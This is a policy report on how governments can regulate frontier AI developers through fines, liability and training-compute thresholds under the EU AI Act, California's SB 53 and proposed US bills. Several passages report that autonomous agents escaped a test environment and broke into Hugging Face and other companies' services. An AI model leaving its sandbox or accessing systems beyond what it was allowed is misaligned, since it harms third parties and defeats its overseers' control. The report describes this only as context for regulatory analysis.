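# Fines, training-compute thresholds and liability in the regulation of frontier AI developers

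## Frontier developers and the powers a regulator can use

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are the usual examples, although each law defines the term differently. A government can influence such companies in three main ways: it can attach duties to training runs above a certain size, fine companies that break rules or cause large losses, and make companies pay the people they harm. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce size-based duties under its AI Act, backed by fines. The United States has no comparable federal statute, though several competing bills are before Congress. General tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies there, and some states have their own AI laws.

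### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model of this kind consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The computer makes a prediction about a piece of data, such as a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this across an enormous dataset. The main stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task, have usually needed far less computation.

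A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to produce a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second, the usual rating of a chip, to the car's speed. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take between eleven and twelve days. The European Commission estimates that a training run of that size costs tens of millions.

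Legislators are interested in training compute because it loosely tracks what a model can do. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and weights increase, but practical abilities arrive less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose preliminary versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though this is still disputed. Either way, a developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, when there is no finished model to test.

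### Why a developer may take too little care

In economics, an externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts a model's chance of causing $500 million in losses from 10 per cent to zero. The developer would bear $50 million of the loss, in repairs and lost business, and outsiders would bear the other $450 million.

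The safeguard is worth buying for society as a whole, since it costs $20 million and removes an expected loss of $50 million. But the developer bears only 10 per cent of that expected loss, or $5 million, so it saves $15 million by going without, even if it has no malice and judges the risk correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure and adds that the incentive to prevent harm weakens further where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Competition can make matters worse, because a company that cuts corners puts pressure on the others to do the same.

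Customers supply some of the missing incentive. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build on an AI model bear safety-related costs of their own, so they pay more for a safer one, and the developer invests in safety to charge the higher price. In the example, if business customers would bear $150 million of the outsiders' losses and could recognise the safer model, they would pay up to $15 million more for it. Together with the developer's own $5 million, that would exactly cover the cost of the safeguard. But this incentive works only through the price customers pay, so people who buy nothing from the developer cannot influence its safety investment this way.

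In July 2026, hundreds of autonomous agents running on OpenAI models escaped another company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen spoke of several cases in which agents had left their test environments and damaged other companies' services.

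### The available powers

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorted legal methods by when they apply, whether they prevent conduct or punish it, and whether a private party or the state initiates them. He had proposed a similar classification in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993). In his examples, a fence around a reservoir prevents pollution before anyone attempts it, a fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes an act whether or not a fire breaks out, and a lawsuit after the fire responds to harm.

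The table applies the same questions to frontier developers, with a column for what the authority must know to use each power well.

| Power | When it acts | Who starts it | What the authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Mostly before harm; incident reports follow an event | The developer under a standing duty, or the authority by request | What to ask for, and whether the answers are complete |
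| Compute thresholds | Before harm, often before release | The legislature sets the level; a developer's training run crosses it | How much compute the run used |
| Audits and evaluations | Before harm, or after an incident | The authority, or an outside evaluator under a standing duty | How to test for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards |
| Orders to change or withdraw a model | Before harm, or while harm continues | The authority, in some proposals through a judge | That the model is dangerous, and that the order would reduce the danger |
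| Fines for breaches | After a breach, with or without harm | The authority | What the rule required, and that the developer broke it |
| Fines tied to harm | After harm | The authority | The size of the loss, and that the developer caused it |
| Liability to victims | After harm | The victim, by suing | Little in advance; the court must establish loss and cause, and often whether the developer took reasonable care |

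Lawyers call the earlier interventions ex ante, or before-the-fact, and the later ones ex post, or after-the-fact. These terms can mislead. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) classifies a fine for a breach as ex post because it follows the violation, but the fine may come long before anyone is harmed. The prospect of an ex post payment also helps prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for one has a reason to avoid it.

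*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU's powers as designed to escalate. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and the Commission's AI Office carries out most of the enforcement work. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, including its source code, and use independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk at Union level, the Commission can request mitigation under *Article 93* (European Commission), which also covers requests to restrict, withdraw or recall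 a model. A developer may instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In early November, OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions about the escaped agents. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Even under a duty to report, a developer cannot disclose what it has not noticed, which is one argument for giving an authority its own means of testing.

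American proposals differ most over who may stop a model and on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is in a House committee, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reportable incident and consultation with other officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic has circulated a draft with a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by persuading a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape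 from its developer's control. This is a developer's preferred design, and under it the department would have to prove a great deal about an event that has not happened. The draft's outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, are presumably meant to supply part of the proof.

Other drafts rely on a general standard of conduct or on the courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their text would override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in AI legislation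 in both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Fines and damages

A company pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, and pays damages to the people it has injured. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, even if it has not identified a victim. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover (its total sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds requested information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

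A person who sues for damages must show a loss and connect it to what the developer did. Usually she must also show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The causal link may be the hardest part to prove. Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's system it was.

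A developer may have to pay both a fine and damages for the same event. American courts treat the violation of a safety statute as strong, sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaks a rule risks a penalty and also weakens its defence against anyone the violation injures. Unless the legislature provides otherwise, courts usually treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. Punitive damages resemble fines because they exceed the victim's loss and serve to punish or deter, but a private plaintiff collects them.

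### Punishing a breach and punishing a result

A state can fine companies for breaking a rule, or wait and fine them for causing harm. Suppose two developers omit the same required safeguard and only one, by bad luck, has an accident. Both would be fined under the first approach, but only the one that had the accident would be fined under the second.

Whether an actor pays for the act itself or only for the harm it causes affects how large the payment must be to deter the act. In an example from Shavell, an act brings the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is undesirable. If the actor pays only when harm occurs, he needs assets of at least 500 to be deterred, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If the state instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough to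 deter him.

Similarly, the developer with the $20 million safeguard saves a net $15 million by going without it, so a fine of slightly more than $15 million would change its decision if the fine were certain. A payment due only after an accident would have to exceed $150 million, on top of the $50 million that the developer loses anyway. Full compensation for the outsiders' $450 million loss would be more than enough, provided that the victims sue, win and find a defendant with the money.

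The main argument for waiting until harm occurs is that the state knows too little to act earlier. A regulator can fine a developer for omitting a safeguard only if someone knew beforehand that the safeguard was worth requiring. Harm provides evidence of danger, and Shavell concludes that later intervention becomes more attractive the less the state knows compared with the parties it regulates. Frontier developers generally know more about their models than any authority does. Virkkunen's remark suggests that this gap may be smaller than the theory assumes, at least for the behaviour of autonomous agents, because developers' own knowledge is also poor.

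Shavell also points out that sanctions for harm cost less to administer, because most dangerous acts cause no harm. For ordinary accidents, he guesses that policing the acts would mean at least a thousand times as many cases. Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment* likewise finds, in its simplest model, that sanctions on acts punish more people to achieve the same deterrence. This objection to punishing dangerous acts is weaker for frontier AI than for road traffic, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and an authority can watch them if it has staff who understand what they are looking at.

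### What a threshold does

A compute threshold determines which developers owe the duties that fines and liability enforce. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using it as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects any of these duties. A threshold has no effect without such duties, which is roughly what happened in the United States when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had tied reporting to a threshold of 10^26 operations.

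A law can cover a company and still miss the incident that matters. The Kill Switch bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill's sponsors introduced it in response to the Hugging Face breach, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and the breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Read literally, the bill might not have required a report of the breach.

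Tort law has no compute threshold, because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A developer that trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP may avoid the AI Act's heavier duties and still be sued in an American court. The compute it used might even count as evidence that it should have foreseen the misuse of a powerful model.

The designer of such a regime first has to decide which developers it covers, using a measure of compute, company size, or both. The regulator then needs ways to check what developers report, and a schedule and procedure for penalties when they break the rules or cause large losses. To compensate victims, the legislature must choose a liability rule and make sure that the money exists when a victim wins. Deciding how to combine these instruments comes last because, as Shavell (1984) proposed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation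 of Safety*, the case for each depends on who understands the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what enforcement costs.

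## Setting a training-compute threshold

A duty that applies before a model's release needs a trigger that the developer can check by then, and preferably before training starts. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends that choice but proposes a smaller role for thresholds than many of their critics assume.

### Why legislators chose compute

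Heim and Koessler mainly argue that training compute correlates with capability. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error tend to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People also rely on it more, so its mistakes matter more.

Compute is also a practical measure. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from its hardware use, and already needs an early estimate to reserve enough chips. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers also have a reason not to cut compute just to stay under the threshold, since with a given training method, less compute produces a weaker model.

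A high threshold leaves out small firms without an explicit exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Few start-ups or universities can spend that much on one model.

More direct measures of danger work poorly as triggers. Risk estimates rest on little historical data. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and a developer can choose the tests or train the model to fail them. Some companies use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw amount of compute for improvements in training methods. But researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to base it on, and an outsider might need a company's trade secrets to verify it.

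Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to serve as an initial filter rather than a measure of risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be only about 0.5. A developer that crosses the threshold should therefore notify the regulator and examine its model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold if the developer may relax them once the model proves harmless.

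A single threshold will also miss some specialised models. Biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110, issued in the US in 2023, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold makes sense, because data quality matters more for these tools and many laboratories could cross it.

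### The lines in force

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and keep it secure.

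A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

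California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Developers that also exceed a revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no procedure for rebuttal, and no agency can designate a model below the compute threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

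Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Yet the European duties are heavier and start at a lower threshold. The right of rebuttal partly makes up for this, but it gives the AI Office more work.

Both thresholds date from a time when training runs were smaller. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's 10^25 threshold covered models at the frontier, while a 10^26 threshold covered only models beyond it. They also estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the frontier would have moved to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP after two years, leaving California's 10^26 threshold a little below it and the EU's far below. A provider whose model barely exceeds 10^25 FLOP today could reasonably dispute the presumption that it matches the most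 advanced models.

### How many models cross each line

As budgets grow and computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many by projecting the total compute developers will devote to training and dividing it among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern. The table gives its forecasts for the cumulative number of models.

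| Threshold | Median, end of 2026 | Median, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models crossing each threshold also rises every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that this could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. The forecast would be too high if developers put more of their compute into a few very large training runs, or used more of it to run models instead of training them.

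Published counts are so far broadly consistent with the projection of 77 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, identified 33 such models up to mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, had counted about 20 from Epoch's data at the end of 2024. An increase of 13 in six months is slightly slower than the pace needed to reach 77. Some of that increase may reflect better searching, since Epoch has to estimate compute for most models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

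Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

These are counts of models, but a regulator deals with companies. Twelve developers built the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. A second model from a company whose procedures the AI Office already knows should take less work than a newcomer's first model. That advantage will disappear if the number of developers grows as fast as the number of models.

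### Better training methods

Regulators have reason to raise a threshold as the number of models grows, but also to lower it as training methods improve. Better model designs, cleaner data and improved training procedures keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold each year.

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP today to reach a certain skill at finding flaws in software, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The same skill takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The table repeats the calculation for faster rates. The costs use Heim and Koessler's rental prices from 2024 and ignore any further fall in the price of computing.

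| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | $70 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $7.8 million |
| 10 times | 10^24 FLOP | $700,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $19,000 |

At the threefold rate, a regulator who wants to keep covering that skill must lower a 10^26 threshold almost to the EU's present level within two years. If the threshold stays at 10^26, a developer training just below it by then could build the equivalent of a 9 × 10^26 model today, and the rules would not apply. At the sixtyfold rate, no threshold would work for long, because a regulator could not find every run costing $19,000. *The Closing Window* makes the same point about a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer chip. The estimates differ so widely that a legislator cannot safely write one rate of decline into a statute.

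Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be 16 times larger in two years. With the ninefold gain in efficiency, the best models would then have the equivalent of 144 times the compute of today's best. A threshold of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then cover many models that no longer stand out, including some from developers who can barely afford the paperwork.

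Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If the concern is a particular skill, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the skill is no less dangerous once better models exist. If the concern is that nobody yet understands the newest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because defences may also improve. A society that has patched its software can tolerate a model that would have been dangerous two years earlier.

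Cheaper chips let more developers afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, but they don't change what the resulting model can do. The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it revises the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that this provision rests on a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips may justify a higher threshold to spare small developers, but the regulator then accepts more risk.

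A threshold may also encourage developers to use less compute, which would undermine it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this argument, but start-ups, academics and Chinese companies under American export controls already have that incentive because their compute is limited. For a developer spending tens of millions on a run, the extra incentive is probably small, unless a planned model would land just above the threshold.

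### Compute spent after training

Inference is the computation a trained model performs to answer a request. A developer can get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason at length, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Neither method adds to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes attach no obligation to inference.

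Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how far inference compute can replace training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, producing ten times as many answers improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. More generally, they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, but they continue in mathematics and coding, where they estimate that a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

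Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the model might perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, even though its own training compute was still below it. They recommend treating such a model as if it had crossed the threshold.

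One answer is that inference is expensive. A developer pays for training once, while a thousandfold increase in inference makes every request cost a thousand times more, so a company serving millions of customers would rather train a better model. This is less reassuring when a user needs only one good answer. A criminal group looking for a way into a bank's network may be willing to pay for a few very expensive requests.

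Another obstacle, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), is that getting past the plateaus takes considerable research, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. The paper still regards inference as a serious threat to compute thresholds. Counting inference towards a threshold would make a system's legal status depend on how people use it, which a developer cannot know when planning a training run. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and covering some further systems above a lower threshold.

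The trade-off figures come from experiments with earlier models, mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they are a rough guide to current systems. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fully correcting for the trade-off in coding, where savings can reach 10,000-fold, would require a regulator to watch hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP, and more models below that.

### Distillation and reuse

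In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability while using far less training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the reduction at up to about tenfold.

For language models, the evidence suggests that a tenfold compute saving from distillation, in which one model learns from another, is near the top of the range. Orca, which learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute but may not perform as well. When researchers compared distilled and ordinary language models at the same level of performance, the best distilled ones needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Tenfold savings at equal performance come from game-playing and similar agents that learned from earlier agents. Developers can also save between 20 and 76 per cent by building a larger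 model around the weights of a smaller one they have already trained.

Even a 2.5-fold reduction in training compute would let a developer build the equivalent of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. A developer might also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only the student model. Whether that works depends on how carefully the authorities look for unreleased models.

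Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. The law could cover every distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, which would lower the European one to 10^24 FLOP. By the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with that much compute. The first rule seems better targeted, because it exempts small models that learned from other small models. But it is harder to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because a developer can collect the teacher's outputs through an ordinary paid account and the regulator may never find out which model was used.

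Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* replies that staying below the compute threshold may not be enough to avoid classification in Europe, since the AI Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators. This safeguard works only if the AI Office tests models below the threshold, and a threshold is useful partly because it spares the office that testing.

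### When the newer model uses less

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, though it concedes that small models sometimes beat large ones. On that view, new dangers should appear first in models above the threshold.

GPT-5 is an exception to the usual pattern of more capable models taking more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch later concluded that GPT-5, a more capable model released that August, had probably used less. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by adding post-training to a smaller model, especially practice on reasoning problems, than by enlarging pre-training again. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably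 use more compute.

This weakens Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators leave post-training out of the compute count. They gave that advice because post-training in 2024 typically used about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. They also doubted that it could let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 did not go that far, but it showed that post-training can reverse the order of two models from the same developer. The European and Californian definitions both count post-training, which now looks like the better choice.

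A reversal of this kind matters mainly when the models are near the threshold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is just below California's threshold, but its estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could easily be on either side.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that anyone can justify a particular compute threshold. None of the policies she examined explained why the line should be at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than higher or lower. To justify a threshold, a legislator would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at that scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that.

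Hooker accepts that some risks grow with scale, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But these effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP, so they cannot explain the thresholds, which rest instead on the belief that future models will bring new and unforeseen risks. When she wrote, no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold and only a handful would have met the European threshold of 10^25. Governments short of technical staff were therefore preparing to scrutinise models that mostly did not exist, for risks they had not clearly specified, while the public was already using models that could do harm.

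Her evidence includes two cases in which a small model easily outperformed a much larger one. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, or weights, beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. But parameter count doesn't measure training compute, since a small model trained on a huge dataset can use more FLOP than a large model trained on little data. These models are also well below the European threshold, so they are stronger evidence about mid-range models than about the most capable ones.

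Hooker was then head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes her case more briefly for policymakers. It contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for collision risk near airports, where good evidence links the measure to harm. Cohere has a commercial interest in the rules, but the comparison is fair because nobody has comparable data linking FLOP to accidents.

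Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects more of compute thresholds than a filter needs to do. A filter can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins, as long as it catches most of the models worth examining and places little burden on developers who cross it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about registration. If the threshold is wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but the government learns who is building what. The paper accepts that rules restricting how developers deploy a model need careful cost-benefit analysis.

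That reply works well for a duty to notify, but less well for the AI Act, which requires costly evaluation and mitigation above the same threshold, though the right of rebuttal helps. Hooker's objection about timing is also weaker now that dozens of models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Her objection that nobody has justified the number still holds, and the Commission will have to address it when it chooses a new threshold.

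### Moving the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. A check need not lead to a change, but changing the threshold that often would make it hard for developers, who plan large runs long in advance, to know which rules will apply when they finish.

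A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number covered each year by a fixed threshold would grow at an accelerating rate. A relative threshold would therefore give a regulator a fairly predictable workload.

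Under this rule, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP once xAI had trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure reach that level. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both widely used, fall below it, though xAI's training run would not have made either model safer.

A relative threshold also makes one company's duties depend on another company's training run, whose size may be secret. A single very large run could release most of the industry from its obligations. The regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the threshold once a year and limiting how far it may rise. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic rule when they learn more about which models are dangerous.

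Hooker prefers a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would catch a capable model that used little compute. But a developer cannot know its model's percentile until the year's other models are out, and it cannot score its own model before training it. An early draft of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have adjusted for better training methods and for distillation, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results, and Heim and Koessler consider such predictions unreliable. The legislature replaced the test with fixed amounts of compute and money.

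The conflict between raising and lowering the threshold is easier to manage with two thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger light duties, and that heavier duties need better evidence. A low threshold, which the regulator reduces as training methods improve, could require only notification and basic information. A higher one that follows the frontier could require full evaluation, and the regulator could extend that requirement to any smaller model whose notification raised concern. The AI Act attaches both sets of duties to 10^25 FLOP, so if the Commission lowers the threshold to see more models, it also imposes evaluation and mitigation on every newly covered provider, unless the provider can rebut the presumption.

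## Measuring and checking the size of a training run

A developer can calculate its training compute either from the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it. An authority that doubts the result has to recalculate it from other records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods and specify which compute to count. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

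### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, making a prediction takes about two operations for every parameter in the model, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

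The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise counting only these active parameters, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series by outside experts for the Commission's research service. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the compute estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold.

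The formula also leaves out the computation used to relate each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the length of the passage. This omission rarely makes much difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent.

### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

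training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps, and language-model training typically achieves utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. The training run passes 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 after about 145 days.

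Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to find. Over the same 145 days, these chips would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60 per cent, so someone who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the run had crossed California's threshold.

### Why the two counts disagree

Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 23 models in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. The gap can reach a factor of two when an estimator has to guess some of the inputs.

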